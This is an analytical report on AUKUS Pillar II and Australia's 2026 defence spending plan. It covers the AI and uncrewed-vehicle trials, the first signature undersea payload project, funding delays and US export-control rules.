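In April 2026 the government published a new NDS and its spending plan, the Integrated Investment Program (IIP), which allots about A$425 billion to equipment and other capability over the decade to 2035–36. The figures below come from an official summary, the Australian Department of Defence's *2026 Integrated Investment Program* (2026), and include two other headings for comparison.

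| Heading | Planned spending | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous and uncrewed systems | A$12–15 billion, already counted under other headings | Up to A$8.1 billion in the air, A$4.5 billion at sea and A$2.4 billion on land |
| Targeting and long-range strike | A$28–35 billion | Longer-range missiles for all three services, and hypersonic weapons |
| Missile defence | A$21–30 billion | Medium-range ground-based air defence, counter-drone systems, new radar aircraft, battle management |
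| Space and cyber | A$27–38 billion | Satellite communications, space sensors, cyber and electronic warfare |
| Undersea warfare | A$94–130 billion | Nuclear-powered submarines, Ghost Shark and other uncrewed vessels |

Writing alongside Hughes and Stewart (2026) in *NDS 2026*, a collection of reactions from ASPI analysts, Davis approved of greater investment in uncrewed systems. The size of the increase is unclear because the new total is lower than the A$16.4–21.4 billion he had drawn from the 2024 plan, although the two figures may not count the same things. Perth USAsia Centre's *The 2026 National Defence Strategy* found that the money would still favour small numbers of valuable machines such as Ghost Bat, with some cheap systems added, which is a modest move towards Davis's high–low mix.

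He noted the plan to develop long-range hypersonic strike weapons and the goal of extending the range of land-based missiles beyond 1,000 km. The Australian Department of Defence says the range of land-based strike has already increased from 40 km to 500 km, and that of sea-based strike from 120 km to 2,500 km. A missile fired from Darwin with a range of 1,000 km could reach ships in the Timor Sea and much of the Banda Sea, but not a launcher in the South China Sea. The summary includes no separate budget or delivery date for hypersonic weapons.

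Davis welcomed a doubling of spending on IAMD and the greater urgency about drones. The government also promised to more than double its investment in counter-drone equipment, according to EX2's *Defence says it will more than double investment in C-UAS capabilities*. But Davis still wanted to know when the interceptors would arrive. The plan contains only a partial answer. Defence Connect quotes it as saying that work on a medium-range system will "commence as a priority from 2026", but names no system and gives no date for its entry into service.

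Australia's national plan thus moved towards Davis's priorities, though undersea warfare alone takes 22 to 31 per cent of the money. Pillar II has not clearly done the same. In October 2026, Shephard's *Five years on* listed common payloads, combat systems and electronic warfare as Pillar II's expected next priorities.

The United States Studies Centre's *Impact and effort* proposes more modest options, all within AI and autonomy. One would combine the Maritime Big Play, a Pillar II exercise using uncrewed vessels, with an American network for coordinating long-range fire. Another would make "contested logistics", the problem of supplying forces under attack, the subject of the next innovation competition. Such projects build on existing exercises and competitions, so they are more likely to meet Davis's deadline than a three-country missile shield, but they would do less about the shortage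 of interceptors.

### What drops out

The cut would most clearly hurt quantum technology. Davis named it in 2021 among the areas that would make AUKUS important, but he said almost nothing about what it would do. The partners planned to include quantum navigation and timing devices in three years of trials, according to CSIS's *AUKUS Pillar Two*. Such devices matter to autonomous systems because an enemy can jam satellite navigation and an underwater vehicle cannot receive it. Dropping quantum from a list of urgent priorities is still reasonable if useful devices are many years away, but Davis does not make that argument or say whether research should continue elsewhere.

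Space is a more surprising omission. In 2021 Davis wrote that denying China and Russia a "decisive 'Pearl Harbor' in space" was "probably the most important goal for AUKUS", as quoted in the Taipei Times. He feared that an attack on satellites would leave the three countries unable to see or communicate at the start of a war. Four years later, his three priorities did not include space, though each depends on it. His drone wall needs satellite links, long-range missiles need a way to find distant targets, and defence against hypersonic weapons needs tracking from orbit.

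Davis may regard satellites as part of missile defence, but the August 2025 article does not say so. Pillar II already included some space work, and the Lowy Institute described space radar as a key feature of it after a ministers' meeting. *AUKUS needs a third pillar* (2025), by a different author in The Strategist, proposed giving space its own pillar. That would lengthen the agenda again, but it gives more weight to the dependence on satellites than Davis's list does. Australia's budget does too, with more money for space and cyber together than for missile defence.

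### Partners beyond the three

Although Davis proposed narrowing Pillar II, he worried that doing so too quickly could carry diplomatic risks, and asked whether it would exclude Japan and South Korea. Japan has worked with Australia and the United States on missile defence and has taken part in Pillar II exercises with autonomous systems. South Korea could bring advanced strike weapons and missile defences.

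These examples support the shorter list, because both countries are strong in the fields he wants to keep. A membership rule could still exclude them. Denmark and Edel report that Japan, South Korea, Canada and New Zealand have all formally signalled interest, and that Pillar II's lack of definition has made it harder for them to judge what they would be joining. If that is right, a clear list would help outsiders, provided the partners let them join individual projects.

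Japan could also cooperate on missile defence outside AUKUS. Defence Connect notes that Australia, Japan and the United States were already referring to a "networked air defence architecture" in April 2024. They could share missile-tracking data through that arrangement without Japan joining Pillar II. Joining would give Japan access to more of the partners' technology, but a fourth government would then have to agree on requirements, secrecy and who builds what, which could slow the deliveries that Davis wants most.

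## Trials, deliveries and export rules: has Pillar II produced usable equipment?

Davis ended his August 2025 article in The Strategist by writing that the test for Pillar II would be whether the partners put "real capability into the hands of warfighters" in the second half of this decade, not whether they produced communiqués and roadmaps. That gives them until about the end of 2029. By December 2026 they had announced many successful trials and a first delivery date of 2027, but apparently no jointly developed equipment in regular service.

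A successful trial is an early step. Barros, in his brief for ASPI, lists further development, acquisition and fielding as the decisions that have to follow. Fielding itself has two parts, so the full sequence runs roughly like this:

1. Demonstration: the equipment works in a trial, under conditions that the organisers mostly control.
2. Development: engineers make it reliable, secure and simple enough for ordinary crews to use and repair.
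3. Acquisition: a government decides to buy it, finds the money and signs a contract.
4. Delivery: the forces receive it and check that it does what the contract promised.
5. Service: a trained unit can use it on operations, with spare parts and support.

The steps can overlap, as they did when Ghost Shark, an Australian programme, reached delivery while still in development. "Into the hands of warfighters" could mean delivery or service, but Davis worries about a war this decade, in which only equipment in service would be much help.

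### The AI trials

Much of Pillar II's AI work belongs to a programme called Resilient and Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Technologies (RAAIT). It puts shared AI models on drones and other uncrewed vehicles, mainly to find targets.

| Date | Place | What the partners tested | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Upavon, England | Drones that detect and track military vehicles | Teams retrained AI models in flight and swapped them between the three countries' drones |
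| Late 2023 | South Australia | British and American robotic ground vehicles, under conditions in which an enemy would try to disrupt them | The partners combined their technology successfully and looked for weaknesses to fix |
| Early 2024 | United States | Drones from all three countries in the same airspace, finding targets for simulated strikes | A joint team retrained the models and sent them back to the drones during the trial |
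| July 2025 | Queensland | Air, land and sea vehicles against a mock amphibious landing | Personnel carried out simulated strikes and reconnaissance under a military headquarters |
| March 2026 | Salisbury Plain, England | Drones and the sharing of data between national systems | A shared command hub passed on mission and sensor data in near real time |

The main novelty at Upavon was retraining the drones' AI models in flight, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023). A model trained to recognise tanks from one set of images may miss an unfamiliar type, or a familiar one in different light. Retraining adjusts the model with new examples, and a drone in flight can receive the new version without landing. The models had some variety to recognise at Upavon, where Janes reported vehicles ranging from a British Challenger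 2 tank to a Soviet-designed troop carrier.

Swapping models may matter more in the long run. Kimberly Sablon, a Pentagon official responsible for AI and autonomy, told Fox News that each country used to build its own models from its own data for its own vehicles. Under RAAIT, the partners can combine any of the three countries' data, models and vehicles. If Australian soldiers collect good images of a new vehicle, a British drone could soon be looking for it. In the trial Sablon described, information went to a human "AI officer" in the operations centre before an Australian drone could act on it.

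Progress beyond demonstration is hard to find. In December 2023 the three defence ministers announced that they would integrate RAAIT into national programmes in 2024 (Australian Department of Defence, *AUKUS trials artificial intelligence in robotic vehicles*, 2024). The department's public list of trials shows the partners still testing the technology in July 2025 and names no unit that uses it. The scale is also small. On Salisbury Plain in 2026, soldiers launched up to six drones at a time, using what an Australian operator called "pretty simple AI software" (Australian Department of Defence, *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics*, 2026). The software divided an area into sectors, which the drones scanned, sending back images. This is useful, and simple software is often easier to put into service, but a group of six drones is far smaller than the swarms Davis has been writing about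 since 2021.

The most promising AI result involves the P-8A, a patrol aircraft that Australia already flies. The partners ran jointly developed algorithms on an Australian P-8A during Talisman Sabre, a large exercise held in Australia in July 2025. The aircraft hunts submarines partly by dropping sonobuoys, floating devices that lower a microphone into the water and radio the sound to the crew.

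A submarine's machinery gives off faint, steady tones. A computer on the aircraft splits the sound from each buoy into frequencies, and a steady tone appears as a line on a screen. Fishing boats and merchant ships produce lines too, and a crew monitoring many buoys can overlook the submarine's. Software can check every buoy at once and point the crew to the most suspicious lines.

It can also help work out where the sound came from. Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres a second, so if a noise reaches one buoy two seconds before it reaches another, its source is about 3 km closer to the first. That puts the submarine somewhere on a curve. A third buoy gives another curve, and the submarine should be where the two cross.

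The Department of Defence says only two things about the design of the AUKUS software: it processes data from all three countries' sonobuoys, and it finds and identifies submarines faster than human operators could alone. The department gives no false-alarm rate, which would largely determine whether crews trust the software. Still, this is probably the AI project closest to operational use, because the aircraft, buoys and crews are already in service.

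*AUKUS Pillar II is not delivering on its promise* (Security and Defence PLuS, August 2025) reported a much harsher verdict from the organisation's executive director, Ian Langford, who said Pillar II had produced "no demonstrator, no deployed prototype". This was an exaggeration, since the P-8A trial and the first joint test flight for hypersonic technology had both taken place in July 2025. Langford added, with more justification, that the partners could point to no capability that AUKUS "brings to the fight today".

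David Nockels, who runs Pillar II in the Australian Department of Defence, rejected the charge that it had delivered nothing. In the department's *AUKUS (Advanced Capabilities) Webinar* in June 2026, he said that much of the work is classified. The public record may therefore understate what the partners have achieved, but secrecy can also hide failures. Secrecy is also hard to reconcile with a strategy of denial, because equipment that an adversary does not know about cannot deter it.

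### Learning to share undersea vehicles

The undersea trials have come closer to something the three navies could use together. Most are part of the Maritime Big Play exercises. In October 2024, operators at Jervis Bay in Australia controlled vehicles off the American coast, while operators in the United States controlled vehicles near Jervis Bay. In July 2025, according to the Royal Navy (2025), a team in Australia communicated with Excalibur, a 12-metre British uncrewed underwater vehicle, while it was submerged on the other side of the world.

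Because radio barely penetrates seawater, the AUKUS partners and Japan used sound at Talisman Sabre to give a large UUV new tasks without bringing it to the surface. But an acoustic message takes ten seconds to travel 15 km and cannot carry much data. An operator can tell a vehicle where to search next but cannot steer it from moment to moment, so the vehicle has to handle most situations by itself.

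A bigger Maritime Big Play followed off Australia's east coast in late 2025, with more than 200 people and about 30 new pieces of equipment. Engineers fixed problems as they came up, a little like the cycle of use and revision that Davis admires in Ukraine. Speartooth, the cheaper Australian UUV, carried payloads from across the partnership. In July 2026 the partners took subsea equipment to Rim of the Pacific (RIMPAC), an exercise in Hawaii, for scenarios about protecting cables and other seabed infrastructure. Naval Today's *Australia and US test subsea and seabed warfare capabilities* (2026) showed an Australian support ship, ADV Guidance, arriving at Pearl Harbor for Pillar II trials.

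The clearest success came on 13 September 2026, when Britain's Excalibur launched an American Mk 48 torpedo at a test range in Scotland. Neither country had launched a torpedo from an uncrewed underwater vehicle before, according to Naval Today's *UK's uncrewed submarine fires torpedo in historic AUKUS trial* (2026). The torpedo weighs about 1.7 tonnes and Excalibur displaces 19 tonnes, so carrying and releasing it safely was an engineering problem. The launch showed that the weapon and vehicle could work together mechanically, electrically and through their software.

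The torpedo was inert (Rafidiarimanda, 2026, *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway*), although Naval Today called the test a "live firing". The US Navy described it as a proof of concept. The test did not show that Excalibur could find or attack a target, and the Royal Navy treats Excalibur as an experimental vessel. The next phase, Project Cutlass, will use a different vehicle, made by Anduril, and will cover command and control and how navies might use such weapons in combat.

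### The first signature project

On 30 May 2026 the three defence ministers announced Pillar II's first "signature project", a set of shared payloads and supporting systems for uncrewed underwater vehicles (UUVs), with delivery starting in 2027. Each country keeps its own vehicles, which will carry shared payloads such as sensors, weapons and communications equipment.

Nockels said that each country will first develop payloads through its own national system, concentrating on a different kind of effect and making the results available for the others to buy. Joint development and production will come later. Australia will begin with payloads it was already considering for its national programme.

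This makes the 2027 date more believable, since nobody has to start from nothing. But Pillar II also deserves less credit for the first deliveries, because Australia might have bought much of the same equipment anyway. AUKUS will contribute by making the equipment interchangeable. If a British sonar fits an Australian vehicle without months of rework, Australia gains a sonar it did not have to develop, the manufacturer gets a bigger market, and prices may fall.

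In November 2026 the project became more specific. Britain will lead on three payloads, planned for all three fleets from 2027, according to Naval Today's *Three new sensor payloads to help AUKUS UUVs detect underwater threats* (2026):

- a synthetic aperture sonar, which combines echoes collected along a vehicle's path into a much sharper picture than a sonar of its size could normally produce
- a sensor for detecting submarines, which the vehicle can leave in the water
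- a "non-kinetic effector", a device meant to affect a target without physically striking it

The announcement came after a Maritime Big Play in San Diego, where Britain supplied 13 uncrewed surface vessels and four underwater gliders for the submarine-hunting part of the exercise. Australian Defence Magazine's *Government unveils AUKUS Pillar 2 payloads* (2026) reported that Australia used the exercise to test some of its payloads for Ghost Shark, Speartooth and the Bluebottle surface vessel.

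Davis welcomed the signature project. He and Justin Bassi, ASPI's executive director, saw Pillar II moving from scientific potential towards operational capability. The Baird Maritime version of their article, *AUKUS pillar two lunges for an operational capability underwater*, calls the 2027 target "a big if". They also quoted the British defence secretary, John Healey, who admitted, "we have talked too much and delivered too little".

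Almost all of Australia's internet traffic passes through 15 submarine cables. In *AUKUS goes for uncrewed capability*, Davis and Bassi want swarms of uncrewed vessels to patrol these cables, which would free crewed submarines to operate farther forward. Davis here presents Pillar II as a way to get more out of Pillar I's submarines, whereas in 2021 he worried that submarines would crowd out everything else.

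The article also partly explains how people could supervise machines under water. Cheap surface vessels would act as gateways, receiving messages by satellite or radio and relaying them to the UUVs. Lasers can reach a submerged vehicle down to about 70 metres. Davis and Bassi say that UUVs would use mines and torpedoes only under human control, which requires resilient connections. But an enemy would have good reason to attack the gateways, and a vehicle that lost contact would have to hold its fire or act without human control.

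Australia is buying some of these gateways. According to McHerron (2026), in *AUKUS Pillar II developments*, the government has announced A$176 million for 40 more Bluebottles, which will bring the navy's fleet to 55. At about A$4.4 million each, they are much closer to the cheap end of Davis's high–low mix than Ghost Shark is. But Australia is buying an Australian vessel, and Pillar II's contribution is again in the payloads.

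The signature project is still between development and acquisition. "Available from 2027" means governments will be able to buy the payloads, but each navy will still have to order them, fit them and train people to use them. If deliveries start on time, at least some of the payloads look achievable for service before 2030. A two-year delay would probably use up all the spare time in Davis's timeline.

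### Why delivery has been slow

Writing in The Strategist, Van der Schyff and Stewart blame the lack of a visible budget. Pillar II's funding is included in existing defence budget lines, they wrote, so companies cannot tell how much the government will spend or when, and hesitate to invest. Projects then get stuck in what defence planners call the "valley of death", the gap between a promising prototype and a funded purchase. Each country also runs its own track of the innovation competitions, which can leave one project on three timetables.

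The competitions are slow as well as small. Australia's accelerator, ASCA, launched the electronic warfare challenge in March 2024 and named two Australian winners in February 2025, with contracts worth just over A$8 million. The maritime challenge opened in March 2025 and drew more than 275 submissions across the three countries. Three Australian companies won just over A$6 million and were due to demonstrate their technology in late 2026, at least 15 months after the competition opened, whereas Davis wants hardware revised within weeks.

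Van der Schyff and Stewart propose two dedicated lines in Australia's defence spending plan, one for equipment the forces could use soon and the other for supply chains. Each package of equipment would have a named leader, a trial every quarter and a date for first use. The government would release money as each package met its milestones and redirect it if the package missed them.

Nockels defended the current arrangement, saying Pillar II has few contracts of its own because the department deliberately runs it through ordinary defence programmes. Too many innovation schemes have struggled in isolation, he argued, whereas a project inside the main spending plan has funding and an owner who wants the result. This is a good answer to the valley of death, but it does not justify the lack of public figures. The department could publish a cost and a first-use date for each payload without moving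 the money.

The lack of figures also makes Davis's test harder to apply. If a Ghost Shark enters service with an Australian payload that fits British and American vehicles, the government can call it a Pillar II success, a critic can reply that Australia would have built it anyway, and both could be right.

Barros wants the partners to choose projects by first agreeing on an operational problem, then checking whether existing equipment, different tactics or better connections between their forces would solve it. They would use experiments only for what remained unsolved. The United States Studies Centre's *AUKUS Pillar II is failing in its mission* similarly called Pillar II "a solution in search of a problem". The signature project is an improvement by this standard, because protecting seabed cables is at least a definite problem.

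The partners could take a long time to agree on a problem, because Australia worries most about its northern approaches and Britain has to think about the North Atlantic. But Barros also suggests measuring the time between agreeing on a need and first fielding equipment that meets it, which would suit Davis well. This measure would reward the partners for finishing projects rather than for holding more demonstrations.

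### Export rules

Even a well-chosen and well-funded project needs permission to move technology across borders. Davis's August 2025 article does not discuss export licensing, though the shared industrial cycle he wants would depend on it.

The main American rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), cover items on the US Munitions List and related technical data and expert help. A company normally needs a State Department licence or other approval before sending any of these abroad. Emailing a controlled design abroad counts as an export, and so does showing it to a foreign engineer inside the United States. The controls still apply after an item is exported. If an Australian company builds a controlled American sensor into its own drone, it generally needs American permission to transfer the drone to another country.

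Waiting for an export licence is a serious problem for engineers who want to change a design after each exercise, though it may be only a nuisance in an ordinary arms sale. Corben and William Greenwalt, a former Pentagon official, argued in 2023 that US export rules would hold Pillar II back unless Washington reformed them.

Since September 2024, companies, universities and agencies that governments approve as "authorised users" have been able to exchange most controlled goods and information within the three countries without separate licences. The State Department issued the final version of the American rule in December 2025.

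Nockels reported that about 620 Australian entities had registered by June 2026. They had given nearly 2,500 notices of intended transfers, and licence-free exports from Australia had passed A$460 million. These figures show that companies use the arrangement, but not that it has sped up Pillar II. Some of the trade would have gone ahead with permits. The total also covers only exports, while Australia's forces depend heavily on imports of American technology.

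The exemption does not cover items on the Excluded Technologies List, which still need a licence. Corben and Greenwalt criticised the list for excluding too much, and Nockels himself called it a barrier. After the defence ministers discussed export rules in Singapore in May 2026, he said the three governments were working to shorten it.

One important group of exclusions comes from the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among 35 countries to limit the spread of missiles and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction. It covers many systems with a range of 300 km or more, including long-range strike missiles and long-range uncrewed aircraft like those Davis wants for his drone wall. It does not cover UUVs, so undersea work is an easier place for Pillar II to start. Australia has been lobbying Congress to relax the treatment of missile technology through the US defence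 authorisation act for fiscal year 2027. Until that happens, licensing is likely to be slowest in some of the areas where Davis most wants fast progress.

Removing licences would leave other obstacles. Van der Schyff and Stewart want reform to cover procurement rules, security clearances and workforce skills. Nockels said companies and officials consistently name cybersecurity as one of the more pressing barriers. The three countries accredit companies' computer systems separately, so a small Australian drone maker could be allowed to receive an American design without a licence but still have to wait until its network met American security standards.
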